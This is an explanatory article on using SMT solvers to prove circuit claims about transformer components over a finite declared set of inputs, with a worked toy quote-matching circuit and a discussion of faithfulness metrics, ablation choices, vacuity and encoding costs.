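# Checking circuit claims with a solver on a finite set of inputs: what a search for counterexamples can and cannot establish about a model

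## Circuits, solvers and the idea of searching for a counterexample

A circuit claim is a statement that a small part of a neural network carries out a particular procedure. Such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how the components of trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers usually support a circuit claim with tests on sampled inputs. In 2026 a few of them began trying to prove such claims, using the kind of solver that software engineers use to verify programs. In the simplest case, the proof shows that the claim holds for every input on a finite, written-down list, called the declared domain D. Working out what this implies for the rest of the network, or for inputs outside D, is a separate and harder problem.

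### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

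The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the embedding. Each layer then adds another vector to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding converts the total at the final position into logits.

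Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) do the adding. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position up to that point, and turns the comparisons into weights that determine how much it copies from each position. It then uses those weights to add up the "value" vectors, which contain the information it copies. An MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, or neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

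Each component adds a separate term to the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one term and run the model with the rest.

### A circuit for closing quotes

Suppose a model has to continue the Python fragment `print("hello`. The closing quote must match the opening one, so here it must be a double quote. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses this as one of 20 small test tasks. Each prompt has two versions that differ only in the opening quote, and the model has to choose between two closing tokens. The task is nearly trivial, which makes it a good test, because everyone agrees on the right rule and any disagreement is about the network.

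Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, then pruned one of them down to the circuit that closes quotes. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at an opening quote of either kind, which marks the quote's position. Another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single quote, which encodes the quote's type. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the final position, the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching closing quote. The circuit has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 edges (single nonzero weights).

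A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to produce a behaviour when run with the rest of the network removed or fixed. Researchers can set the contribution of everything outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) or freeze it at its average over some dataset (mean ablation), as Gao and colleagues did. The definition in Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, covers both methods because it only requires constant values outside the circuit. Researchers also choose the size of a component, which might be a neuron or an entire layer.

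### How researchers usually support a circuit claim

Researchers usually test a circuit by running it on its own on a set of prompts and measuring how well it performs. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits carefully by the standards of the field. They looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target average loss on the task. They then deleted that circuit and kept everything else, and performance fell badly. They also spent about a working day on each of three circuits, reading the mechanism by hand and checking their descriptions of the nodes by changing activations and watching the effect.

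Others report a score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a pair of them that goes back to earlier work by Marks and colleagues. Choose some measure *m* of how well the task is going. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the model with everything ablated. Then

faithfulness(C) = average of [m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] ÷ average of [m(M, x) − m(∅, x)],

with both averages running over a dataset of prompts x. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone recovers, on average, the whole of the model's performance. The companion score, completeness, measures how much performance survives when the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest.

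Because faithfulness is computed from averages, a perfect score doesn't rule out errors on individual prompts. Suppose *m* is the logit of the right quote minus the logit of the wrong one. On two prompts, the full model gets 2 both times, the circuit gets 5 and then −1, and the ablated model gets 0 both times. The circuit and the full model both average 2, so faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though the circuit picks the wrong quote on the second prompt.

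A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the method of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed this for several well-known circuits, including the most studied circuit in a language model, the one for indirect object identification (finishing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"). The researchers who discovered that circuit had specified it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. A faithfulness score therefore applies to a circuit in combination with a particular dataset, measure and ablation method.

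The usual evidence is still useful. It describes typical behaviour, which is what people want to know about for many purposes, but it can't support a claim about every input. Hadad and colleagues make a similar complaint about the methods for finding circuits, most of which are heuristics or approximations with no guarantee.

### From a sample to every input

A single failure refutes a claim about every input. Suppose D contains 128 token sequences and the quote circuit is wrong on exactly one of them. A researcher who tests 100 sequences picked at random has a 22% chance (28 in 128) of missing that one and reporting a perfect record, while a researcher who tests all 128 is certain to find it. If the circuit is right on all 128, the test run is a mathematical proof of the claim on D, because it covers every sequence in the set.

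In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), the independent researcher Neel Somani works with domains of 128 inputs and acknowledges that running all of them is enough to compare a circuit with a rule. Somani treats that comparison as a sanity check and expects the solver to be useful elsewhere.

A loop over inputs is not always enough, partly because the number of possible inputs grows quickly with their length. With a vocabulary of 32 tokens, there are 2<sup>50</sup> sequences of length ten, about a million billion. Some claims also involve quantities that can't be listed at all. The claim "the decision stays the same under every small change to the final residual vector" covers infinitely many changes, even with only 128 prompts.

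Both cases yield to the same manoeuvre, which is to turn the claim round. "The circuit is right on every x in D" is false exactly when some x in D makes it wrong. So the researcher writes down what a failure would look like and searches for one:

find an x in D such that d(C, x) ≠ P(x).

Here d(C, x), the projected decision, is whichever of the two quote tokens gets the higher logit from the circuit C on input x. P(x) is the output of the reference program, which follows the rule "match the opening quote". An x in D for which d(C, x) and P(x) differ is a counterexample, and anyone can run it through the circuit to confirm the failure. If no such x exists, the claim holds throughout D.

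Searching for a while without finding a counterexample does not prove that none exists, as in the 100-out-of-128 case. The search has to end with a proof that there is none.

### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. SMT-LIB, the initiative that maintains the field's common language and benchmark problems, describes it as the study of methods for checking whether logical formulas are satisfiable with respect to some background theory, such as arithmetic. The user gives the solver a set of constraints, and the solver works out whether they can all hold at once. For example, no two numbers satisfy x + y > 3, x < 1 and y < 1, because the last two constraints keep x + y below 2. If the last constraint is y < 3 instead, x = 0.5 and y = 2.9 is a solution.

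A typical SMT solver splits the work between two parts. One handles the "and", "or" and "not", and commits to one branch of each "or" at a time. The other, built for the theory in question, checks whether the arithmetic on the current branches is consistent. If it isn't, the solver backs up and tries other branches until it finds a solution or has ruled out every combination.

There are three possible results, which the documentation page cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs* sets out for one such solver:

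- **Satisfiable.** The constraints can all hold, and the solver can supply values that make them hold. When the constraints describe a failure of the circuit, those values are the counterexample.
- **Unsatisfiable.** No values whatever make the constraints hold. For a circuit query this is the clean result: no counterexample exists in D.
- **Unknown.** The solver could not settle the matter. Its procedure may be incomplete for that class of problem, or it may have hit a limit on time or some other resource.

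An "unknown" result leaves the claim as open as it was before and does not count as a weak pass, even if the query ran for a week before reaching its time limit.

A very small network shows how an unsatisfiable result can cover infinitely many inputs. The network takes any real number x and computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The claim is that the output always equals x, so the solver searches for an x where the output differs from x. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero, so there are four combinations to consider.

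1. First active, second inactive. Then x ≥ 0 and the output is x − 0 = x. No failure.
2. First inactive, second active. Then x ≤ 0 and the output is 0 − (−x) = x. No failure.
3. Both active. Then x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 and the output is 0. No failure.
4. Both inactive. Again x = 0 and the output is 0. No failure.

Every branch ends in a contradiction, so the query is unsatisfiable and the claim is true of every real number. Running the network on examples could not have established that, no matter how many were tried. However, the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Two ReLUs gave four combinations, and *n* ReLUs give up to 2<sup>n</sup>.

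### From aircraft networks to circuits

That growth held the field back for years. When Katz, Barrett and colleagues began the work published as *Reluplex* (2017), dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, with about 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. They showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so they expected any method to be slow in the worst case. Their algorithm delays branching. It starts from the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, and lets the ReLU relations fail temporarily while it repairs them one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair isn't working, and many ReLUs never need splitting.

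They tried it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They could not have checked every input individually because the inputs were continuous sensor readings.

Marabou, a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex, followed in 2019. At first it supported only ReLU and maximum operations. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that handles more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint. This version can also produce a certificate for an unsatisfiable result, which a proof checker then checks step by step.

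This work concerned the inputs and outputs of small, whole networks, not what each internal part did. Somani applied the solver to language-model circuits in *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), posted on the forum Hacker News on 6 January. The project starts from the circuits that Gao and colleagues released, including the one for quote closing. The software fits a tiny ReLU network (a surrogate) to the circuit and searches for a short Python program that might describe the same behaviour. An SMT solver then either proves that the program and the surrogate agree on every sequence in a bounded domain or returns a sequence on which they differ.

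Hadad and colleagues, including Katz, who co-developed Reluplex, came to the problem from verification research a month later. They work with image models and compare the circuit with the full model, whereas Somani compares it with a written rule. They give the circuit and the model the same input and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs across a continuous region of inputs. Circuits they had found by sampling could stop agreeing with the model after very small changes to the input.

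*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, May 2026) argues that examples, ablations and manual reasoning leave a gap between finding a plausible circuit and proving what it does. It aims for claims that hold for every input in a bounded domain, with no probabilities and no reliance on sampling. Somani compares this to work on large software systems, where nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but people do prove that particular routines inside it are memory-safe. This approach gives up a great deal of scope in return for certainty, and Somani says the work does not verify a full language model.

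The paper's May abstract reports that direct verification remained intractable at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The 28 July revision reports a proof at that scale, but in a copy of the model that Somani had altered to make the proof possible. The proof covers a three-edge quote-closing circuit on 1,280 listed prompts.

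## Writing a claim that a solver can refute

A solver can check a claim only if it is exact enough that a particular input could prove it false, and "this circuit closes quotes" is too vague for that. To make the claim exact, a researcher has to specify seven things: the inputs, the candidate answers, the reference program, the edges that make up the circuit, what it means to delete an edge, which changes to an input count as irrelevant, and where in the circuit small disturbances enter. Somani counts such choices as part of the specification, since without them there would be nothing precise to check. Each choice also leaves something out, and a search that finds no counterexample provides no evidence about what the researcher left out.

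### A toy circuit

For example, one circuit small enough to work out by hand takes strings of three characters, made from the double quote, the single quote and the letters a and b, with exactly one quote mark in each string. The quote mark can be either type and in any of three positions, and the other two positions each hold one of two letters, so D contains 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strings, such as `a"b`. The reference program P returns the type of the first quote mark.

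The circuit computes

m = (number of double quotes) − (number of single quotes) + 0.5

and answers "double" if m is positive and "single" otherwise. In a transformer, m would be the logit of the double quote minus the logit of the single quote. The circuit has two edges, one carrying the count of doubles and the other the count of singles. The 0.5 is a constant that stays in place whatever happens to the edges. On `a"b`, m is 1.5, and on `a'b` it is −0.5.

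### The inputs, the answers and the rule

The toy domain leaves out longer strings, strings with no quote mark and, most importantly, strings with two or more. Each of its 24 strings has exactly one quote mark, so "match the first quote", "match the last quote" and "pick the more common quote" always give the same answer, and no search over D can reveal which of these rules the circuit follows. Real quote circuits raise the same problem. Somani points out that choosing a quote-closing domain doesn't determine the algorithm, which might track the first quote, the last quote or whether the number of quotes is odd, or might exploit some accident of the domain.

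The candidate tokens form a set T, here the two quote marks. For a model or circuit F, the projected decision d(F, x) is the token t in T with the highest logit F<sub>t</sub>(x). This ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If a model gives the double quote a logit of 2, the single quote 1 and a newline 9, its projected decision is "double", although the model would almost certainly print a newline. Restricting the comparison to a few candidates is common throughout circuit research, not just in formal proofs. For example, *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) scores a circuit as correct when the right token outranks a short list of alternatives.

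The claim needs a rule for ties, and in the toy a tie (m = 0) goes to "single". The researcher also has to check how the tokenizer splits the text. Gao and colleagues used opening tokens that join a bracket to a quote mark, because a quote mark alone might end up in many different tokens.

With D, T and P in place, the first property can be written down. **Projected functional equivalence** means that the circuit and the reference program agree on every input in D:

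∀x ∈ D: d(C, x) = P(x).

The symbol ∀ means "for all". The claim concerns only answers, so a circuit that gets the right answer satisfies it even if its method is completely different from P's. For example, the toy circuit satisfies the claim by counting, whereas P looks for the first quote mark.

### The edges and what deletion means

An edge can be a single weight or a connection that carries a whole vector. The nine edges in the quote circuit of Gao and colleagues are single weights, out of 41 that connect its main components to the rest of the network. Somani describes a much coarser graph, whose nodes are the embeddings, attention outputs, MLP outputs and logits, so one edge can carry a whole vector. Senthil Kumar, who retrains models to make their circuits smaller, uses one node per attention head and one per MLP, which gives the small version of GPT-2 2,041 possible edges. Edge counts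 from these projects are therefore not comparable, and a circuit with only three edges can still do a lot of computation inside its nodes.

Somani deletes an edge by setting its contribution to zero. The usual objection is that zero is an arbitrary value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, note that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Senthil Kumar avoids zeroing because it can push activations outside their normal range, and then nobody can tell whether the edge mattered or the network was in an unfamiliar state. Senthil Kumar instead uses the value from a paired prompt that has the same form but a different right answer. Gao and colleagues use an average.

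The choice changes the results even in the toy. The string `a'b` normally gives m = −0.5 and the answer "single". Its paired prompt is `a"b`, and the average of each count over D is 0.5.

| What replaces the deleted count | Doubles edge deleted | Singles edge deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | m = −0.5, "single" | m = 0.5, "double" |
| Average over D | m = 0, "single" | m = 0, "single" |
| Value from the paired prompt | m = 0.5, "double" | m = 0.5, "double" |

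When ablation replaces values with zeros, only the singles edge affects the answer to this string. When it uses values from paired prompts, both edges do. When it uses averages, neither does, but only because ties go to "single". The ablation method therefore affects more than a circuit's faithfulness score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* suggests that it also affects which algorithm the circuit has to perform.

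All the alternatives have blind spots. If a component behaves identically on both prompts of a pair, swapping values between them has no effect, so the component seems irrelevant. Gao and colleagues give the example of a task in which the model has to track a variable. The variable's name differs between pairs but not within them, so swapping misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. They prefer averages for this reason, but accept that a stricter test would let each discarded node take any value it took in pretraining. Their early results suggested that this test is much harder to pass.

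Once the researcher has fixed the set of kept edges E and the meaning of deletion, the second property is available. **Edge necessity** means that every kept edge makes a difference to the decision somewhere in D:

∀e ∈ E, ∃x ∈ D: d(C, x) ≠ d(C∖e, x).

Here ∃ means "there is at least one", and C∖e is the circuit without edge e. An edge would count as necessary even if deleting it changed the decision on only one prompt out of 1,280. Senthil Kumar instead counts an edge as individually necessary only if deleting it lowers accuracy by at least 0.05, which would be 64 more errors on 1,280 prompts.

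Edge necessity also considers only one deletion at a time. If a circuit agrees with P throughout D, any changed answer is wrong, so edge necessity amounts to what Hadad and colleagues call local minimality, which means that removing any single element breaks the circuit. They show how this can mislead with a small logical network whose three components output x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>1</sub>, each of them 0 or 1. The network combines these outputs with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of x<sub>1</sub> cancel out, so the result is x<sub>2</sub>. Deleting only one copy makes the result wrong whenever x<sub>1</sub> is 1, because the remaining copy no longer cancels. Deleting both gives x<sub>2</sub> again, so the network needs neither copy, even though all three components are necessary by the one-at-a-time test.

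Hadad and colleagues therefore define two stronger grades of minimality. A circuit is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it works, and cardinally minimal if no smaller circuit anywhere in the network works. Senthil Kumar tested 19 circuits with at most 13 edges for subset-minimality by trying every subset of each. A subset counted as adequate if it kept accuracy within 0.05 of the full model's. Eleven circuits were subset-minimal. The other eight contained a smaller adequate subset, and in the worst case 3 of the circuit's 12 edges were enough.

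Somani claims edge necessity but explicitly does not claim global minimality. Testing the three-edge quote circuit at GPT-2 scale for subset-minimality would take little compute, because three edges have only eight subsets. The test would not rule out that some other, smaller set of edges could perform the task.

### Changes that should make no difference

A quote circuit ought to give the same answer whatever letters surround the quote mark. To state this, the researcher defines a relation R(x, x′) that holds when x and x′ differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. In the toy, R can link two strings when they have the same quote mark in the same place. Each string then has three partners with different letters. **Task-relevant invariance** means that linked inputs always get the same decision:

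∀x, x′ ∈ D: R(x, x′) ⇒ d(C, x) = d(C, x′).

The arrow means "implies". The claim covers only the kinds of variation that R includes. The relation above doesn't include moving the quote mark, for example. A looser relation that links any two strings with the same type of quote gives each string eleven partners and makes the claim stronger.

An invariant circuit can still be wrong. For example, a circuit that answers "double" to every input is invariant under every possible relation, but wrong on half the toy domain. If a circuit agrees with P throughout D, and P gives linked inputs the same answer, the circuit is also invariant. A separate invariance proof therefore adds information mainly when equivalence has failed or nobody has proved it.

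The fourth property deals with disturbances inside the circuit. Let r(x) be the circuit's final residual, the vector it produces just before any final normalization and the unembedding, and let G(r) be the projected decision that follows from r. **Final-residual robustness** means that no small change to this vector alters the decision:

∀x ∈ D, ∀η with ‖η‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε: G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)).

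Here η is a vector of changes, one for each entry of r, and the condition ‖η‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε means that no entry moves by more than ε in either direction.

If there are two candidate tokens and no final normalization, some short algebra gives the largest safe disturbance. The difference between the two logits is then a weighted sum of the entries of r, plus perhaps a constant. Call the weights w<sub>i</sub>. Moving every entry by at most ε shifts the difference by at most ε times the sum of |w<sub>i</sub>|, so the decision is safe as long as ε is smaller than

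ρ(x) = |difference between the logits| ÷ Σ|w<sub>i</sub>|.

The July revision of Somani's paper certifies a radius ρ(x) for models without normalization. The radius depends on where the disturbance enters. If the toy's final residual is the single number m, the radius on `a'b` is 0.5. If the residual is the pair of counts, the radius is 0.25, because both counts can change at once and their effects add.

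Disturbing only the final residual also leaves everything upstream untested, so a slight change to an embedding might still grow as it passes through the layers. One guarantee from Hadad and colleagues varies the input itself. Another varies the activations of the components outside the circuit, over every value those components could take across a region of inputs. It requires the output to stay within a fixed distance of the full model's. Because this guarantee covers a whole range of replacement values, it also addresses the argument about zeros and averages.

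### One witness or every input

Equivalence, invariance and robustness are claims about all of D, so a single failure refutes them. Edge necessity means that, for each edge in the circuit, deleting that edge changes the decision on at least one prompt in D. A researcher can prove this by finding one such prompt per edge, so a three-edge circuit needs at most three prompts. To refute it, the researcher has to show that deleting some edge doesn't change the decision on any prompt in D.

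This reverses the meaning of the solver's output. For equivalence, the researcher hopes for "unsatisfiable". For necessity, there is a separate query for each edge:

find an x in D such that d(C, x) ≠ d(C∖e, x).

Here "satisfiable" is the good result, and the x that the solver returns is the witness. "Unsatisfiable" proves that the edge is idle on D, as the toy's doubles edge is under zero ablation.

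Adding inputs to D makes equivalence harder to satisfy and edge necessity easier, since existing witnesses still count and the new inputs may provide more. A researcher who enlarges D until every edge has a witness should therefore prove equivalence again on the enlarged domain.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A claim about every case is vacuously true when there are no cases. Suppose someone wants to prove that later quote marks don't affect the toy circuit, and defines R(x, x′) to hold when x′ has the same first quote mark as x plus a second one of the other type. Every string in D has exactly one quote mark, so R links no strings and the solver reports "unsatisfiable". It would do so for any circuit, including this one, which counts every quote mark in the string. A relation that links each string only to itself also makes the claim true for any circuit, because a circuit always gives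 the same answer to the same string.

Researchers in model checking, which tests whether a system meets a requirement in all its possible runs, have known about this problem for decades. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Kupferman and Vardi (2003) give the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system in which requests never occur. They recommend suspecting an error even when a check succeeds. Beer and colleagues had earlier devised a way to detect such cases and produce an "interesting witness", which in this example is a run that contains a request and satisfies the requirement. Kupferman and Vardi adopted a stricter test, in which every part of the requirement must affect whether it holds. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about the software that controls AI agents, vacuity checks have since become a standard step in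 commercial model checkers.

Both ideas apply to circuits. An interesting witness for invariance is a pair of different inputs that R links, and a researcher can report how many such pairs there are. The toy's letter-changing relation links 36 pairs. The stricter test drops R and requires all inputs to get the same decision. This should make the claim false, and for the toy circuit it does. If the claim stayed true, the circuit would be giving the same answer to every input, and the original claim would hold whatever R was.

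An equivalence claim can pass on an empty domain, but an edge-necessity claim can't if the circuit has any edges, because it requires a witness input for each edge.

Vacuity is still a problem in software verification. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts that language models had written for Verus, a tool that uses an SMT solver to verify Rust programs. A contract states which inputs a function accepts and what it guarantees about the output. If the contract allows no inputs, or every output satisfies the guarantee, any program passes. The study examined 13,716 generated files. Of those that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% were not flagged by any of three further checks: one for vacuity, one on test cases and one against a reference contract.

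Vacuity accounts for only some of those flags, because a contract can be too weak without being vacuous. A vacuity check wouldn't have caught the problem with one contract, for a function that had to return a shortest list from a collection. The contract required the right length but not that the list come from the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3] it would have allowed [9].

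A nonempty domain can still have far fewer distinct cases than rows. The domain in Somani's GPT-2 pilot had 128 rows, but they were 16 templates repeated eight times. A proof over all 128 rows would have been valid but would have covered only 16 distinct cases. Repetition also distorts test scores, because each mistake on a template counts as eight errors.

The final GPT-2 domain has 1,280 unique prompts. A deterministic program generates them without using the model's outputs, so the selection can't favour prompts that the model gets right. Somani publishes a record of the domain's templates, the positions of the opening quotes and the range of prompt lengths. It also includes a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Anyone can use the hashes to confirm that a proof and a later test concern the same prompts. They can also count the different hashes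 to check for duplicate prompts, and the pilot's 128 rows would have had only 16.

Unique strings can still lack variety, and the coverage counts help check for this. The toy domain D has 24 different strings, spread evenly over the three positions and two types of quote. But the circuit's formula uses only the numbers of double and single quotes, and each string in D has exactly one quote, either double or single. A proof over all 24 strings therefore covers only two distinct cases for this circuit.

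## Encoding the circuit and running the search

To encode a circuit for a solver, a researcher creates a variable for every number the circuit computes and writes constraints that relate each variable to the ones it depends on. The trained weights are constants in these constraints. The researcher then adds a constraint that describes a failure.

### How each operation becomes constraints

The encoding starts with the input. Each position in the text gets one 0-or-1 variable per possible token, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. The embedding at that position is a weighted sum of the variables. Further constraints restrict the input to sequences in D.

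An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Each output becomes one equation, such as y = 0.3x<sub>1</sub> − 1.2x<sub>2</sub> + 0.5. Affine maps produce the queries, keys, values and logits, and they make up all of an MLP except its non-linear function. Each component's output is added to the residual stream, so deleting an edge by zero ablation removes a term from an equation.

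For the non-linear function, Somani replaces GELU, the smooth curve that GPT-2 uses, with LeakyReLU. This leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small constant α. It becomes two branches:

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x < 0 and y = αx).

Attention takes more work to encode. A standard transformer turns attention scores into weights with softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. No finite set of linear branches reproduces an exponential exactly. Sparsemax, a substitute for softmax, subtracts the same threshold τ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing τ so that the weights add up to 1. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) encodes sparsemax step by step. With scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, the calculation runs as follows.

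1. Sort the scores from largest to smallest.
2. Count how many will get a positive weight. The k-th score qualifies if 1 + k × (the k-th score) is greater than the sum of the first k scores. Here 2 > 1 and 2.2 > 1.6, but −0.5 is not greater than 1.1, so two scores qualify.
3. Add up the qualifying scores, subtract 1 and divide by their number. This gives τ = (1.6 − 1) / 2 = 0.3.
4. Subtract τ from every score and replace negatives with zero. The weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

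When the scores aren't fixed, the solver has to allow for every possible set of qualifying positions, and n positions have 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 such sets. For any one set, the last two steps are linear because the divisor is a known number. Liao and colleagues avoided listing the sets by using 0-or-1 variables for the sorting and counting, but this makes the count a variable, and dividing by it takes a quadratic constraint.

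GPT-2's normalization, LayerNorm, is also awkward to encode. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which requires a division and a square root that both depend on the input. Liao and colleagues left out the division. Somani designed a replacement called Signed L1 BandNorm, which subtracts the mean, separates the positive entries from the negative ones, and adds up the absolute values in each group. If a group's total is above an upper limit, BandNorm shrinks it with a threshold, much as sparsemax does. If the total is below a lower limit, BandNorm raises the group's nonzero entries. It then recombines the groups, subtracts the mean again, and applies a learned scale and shift. All of these steps reduce to linear pieces and comparisons.

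These substitutions make the model somewhat worse at predicting text. Somani trained GPT-2-sized models with and without them, and the unmodified model reached a validation loss of 3.134 (lower is better). Sparsemax alone added 0.063 to the loss and BandNorm alone added 0.184. All three replacements together added 0.196, so the change in normalization accounts for most of the increase.

### Where the arithmetic stops being linear

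If a circuit multiplies variables only by constants, its constraints belong to linear real arithmetic, which SMT-LIB describes as Boolean combinations of inequations between linear polynomials over real variables. Solvers handle this fragment well. *Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3* (Bjørner and Nachmanson, 2025), a set of lecture slides by two developers of the widely used SMT solver Z3, summarizes the theory. When all the constraints are joined by "and", a solver can decide in polynomial time whether they can hold together. Allowing "or" makes the problem NP-hard, and Reluplex tried to delay the resulting growth in branches. A complete procedure will still always reach "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" if it has enough time.

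Z3 also does its arithmetic with exact fractions of any length rather than rounded decimals. Exact arithmetic is valuable in a proof but slow, and Bjørner and Nachmanson call it a show-stopper for applications like Marabou that rely heavily on linear programming.

Attention makes the problem nonlinear in two places. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and if the tokens are not fixed, both are variables. The head then multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, and again both are variables. Sparsemax removes the exponentials but leaves both multiplications, because it is applied between them. Somani therefore calls the redesigned architecture "SMT-representable" and distinguishes this from being tractable.

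Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, part of the documentation for Z3, warns that nonlinear real arithmetic takes a lot of computation and that Z3 may return "unknown" or never stop. Z3 can treat a product as an unrelated variable and add facts about multiplication as needed. Suppose the constraints are x > 1, y > 1 and xy < 1. If m stands for xy, the linear part of the solver accepts x = 2, y = 2 and m = 0. Since 2 × 2 isn't 0, the solver adds the fact that m ≥ y whenever x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0. Now m has to be both above 1 and below 1, so the constraints are unsatisfiable. One added fact is enough here, but an attention layer may contain thousands of products.

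A better solver would not remove all of the difficulty. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied the largest value of a single attention head's output in a chosen direction. If two tokens, one of them supplying the query, can each vary within a box (a range for every coordinate), deciding whether the output can reach a given level is NP-hard, even when the value vectors are constant. Ataei also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always estimate this largest value to within 1/200 of the output's range once the scores can vary by a moderate amount.

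Ataei showed that if the query is fixed, the exact worst case takes polynomial time to compute, to any required accuracy, even with softmax in place. The same is true when the query varies, if each token comes from an explicit list of candidates. Softmax is therefore not what makes the general problem hard. Circuit claims on a declared domain are about listed tokens, so a solver that treats queries and keys as free variables may be solving a much harder problem than the claim requires.

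Even a one-layer transformer can take a long time to check. Liao and colleagues tested one that used ten time steps of driving data to predict whether a car was about to leave its lane. They let only the last time step vary and searched for the smallest change that would alter the prediction. The encoding still had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. They used Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, rather than an SMT solver. The search took an average of 2,367 seconds over five test inputs, and at least one run hit the time limit of about an hour. Tighter bounds on the sparsemax outputs, together with a search that worked outwards from the original input, cut the average to 223 seconds.

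### The toy circuit by hand

The toy circuit has no products, so a person can do the solver's job. Its domain D contains 24 three-character strings with exactly one quote mark each. Write c<sub>d</sub> for the number of double quotes and c<sub>s</sub> for the number of single quotes. The constraints are

c<sub>d</sub> + c<sub>s</sub> = 1 and m = c<sub>d</sub> − c<sub>s</sub> + 0.5,

where both counts are whole numbers and neither is negative. The circuit answers "double" if m > 0 and "single" otherwise, and the reference program returns the type of the first quote mark.

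A counterexample to equivalence would have to take one of two forms.

1. The circuit answers "double" and the program answers "single". Then the string contains a single quote, so c<sub>s</sub> = 1 and c<sub>d</sub> = 0. That makes m = −0.5, but "double" requires m > 0.
2. The circuit answers "single" and the program answers "double". Then c<sub>d</sub> = 1 and c<sub>s</sub> = 0, so m = 1.5, but "single" requires m ≤ 0.

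Both branches end in a contradiction. The query is unsatisfiable, and the circuit agrees with the program throughout D.

To check whether an edge is necessary, the encoding includes two copies of the circuit with the same input, one of them without that edge. Under zero ablation, the missing edge's contribution is set to zero.

| Circuit | 12 strings with a double quote | 12 strings with a single quote |
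|---|---|---|
| Complete | m = 1.5, "double" | m = −0.5, "single" |
| Singles edge deleted | m = 1.5, "double" | m = 0.5, "double" |
| Doubles edge deleted | m = 0.5, "double" | m = −0.5, "single" |

Deleting the singles edge changes the answer on all 12 single-quote strings, so any of them can serve as a witness. Deleting the doubles edge changes no answers, so that query is unsatisfiable and edge necessity fails. The circuit gives the right answer on every input in D, but the explanation "it compares the two counts" includes an edge that doesn't affect those answers, since counting single quotes is enough to produce them.

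A larger domain can reverse both results. Suppose D also includes the string `'"a`, which has one quote of each type. The counts cancel, so m = 0.5 and the circuit answers "double", but the first quote is single. This string is a counterexample to equivalence. It is also a witness for the doubles edge, because deleting that edge gives m = −0.5 and changes the answer to "single". Edge necessity now holds because of this string, even though deleting the edge corrects the circuit's answer on it.

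### The robustness radius

The last property concerns small disturbances to the final residual r, which in the toy is the pair (c<sub>d</sub>, c<sub>s</sub>). The unembedding gives each candidate token a vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with r, plus any constant. For the toy, take u<sub>double</sub> = (1, 0) and u<sub>single</sub> = (0, 1), and add the constant 0.5 to the "double" logit. The margin between the two logits is then

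m = (u<sub>double</sub> − u<sub>single</sub>) · r + 0.5.

The weights that turn r into the margin are therefore the entries of u<sub>double</sub> − u<sub>single</sub>. The sum of their absolute values is the vector's L1 norm, written ‖·‖<sub>1</sub>, so the formula for the largest safe disturbance becomes

ρ(x) = |m(x)| / ‖u<sub>double</sub> − u<sub>single</sub>‖<sub>1</sub>.

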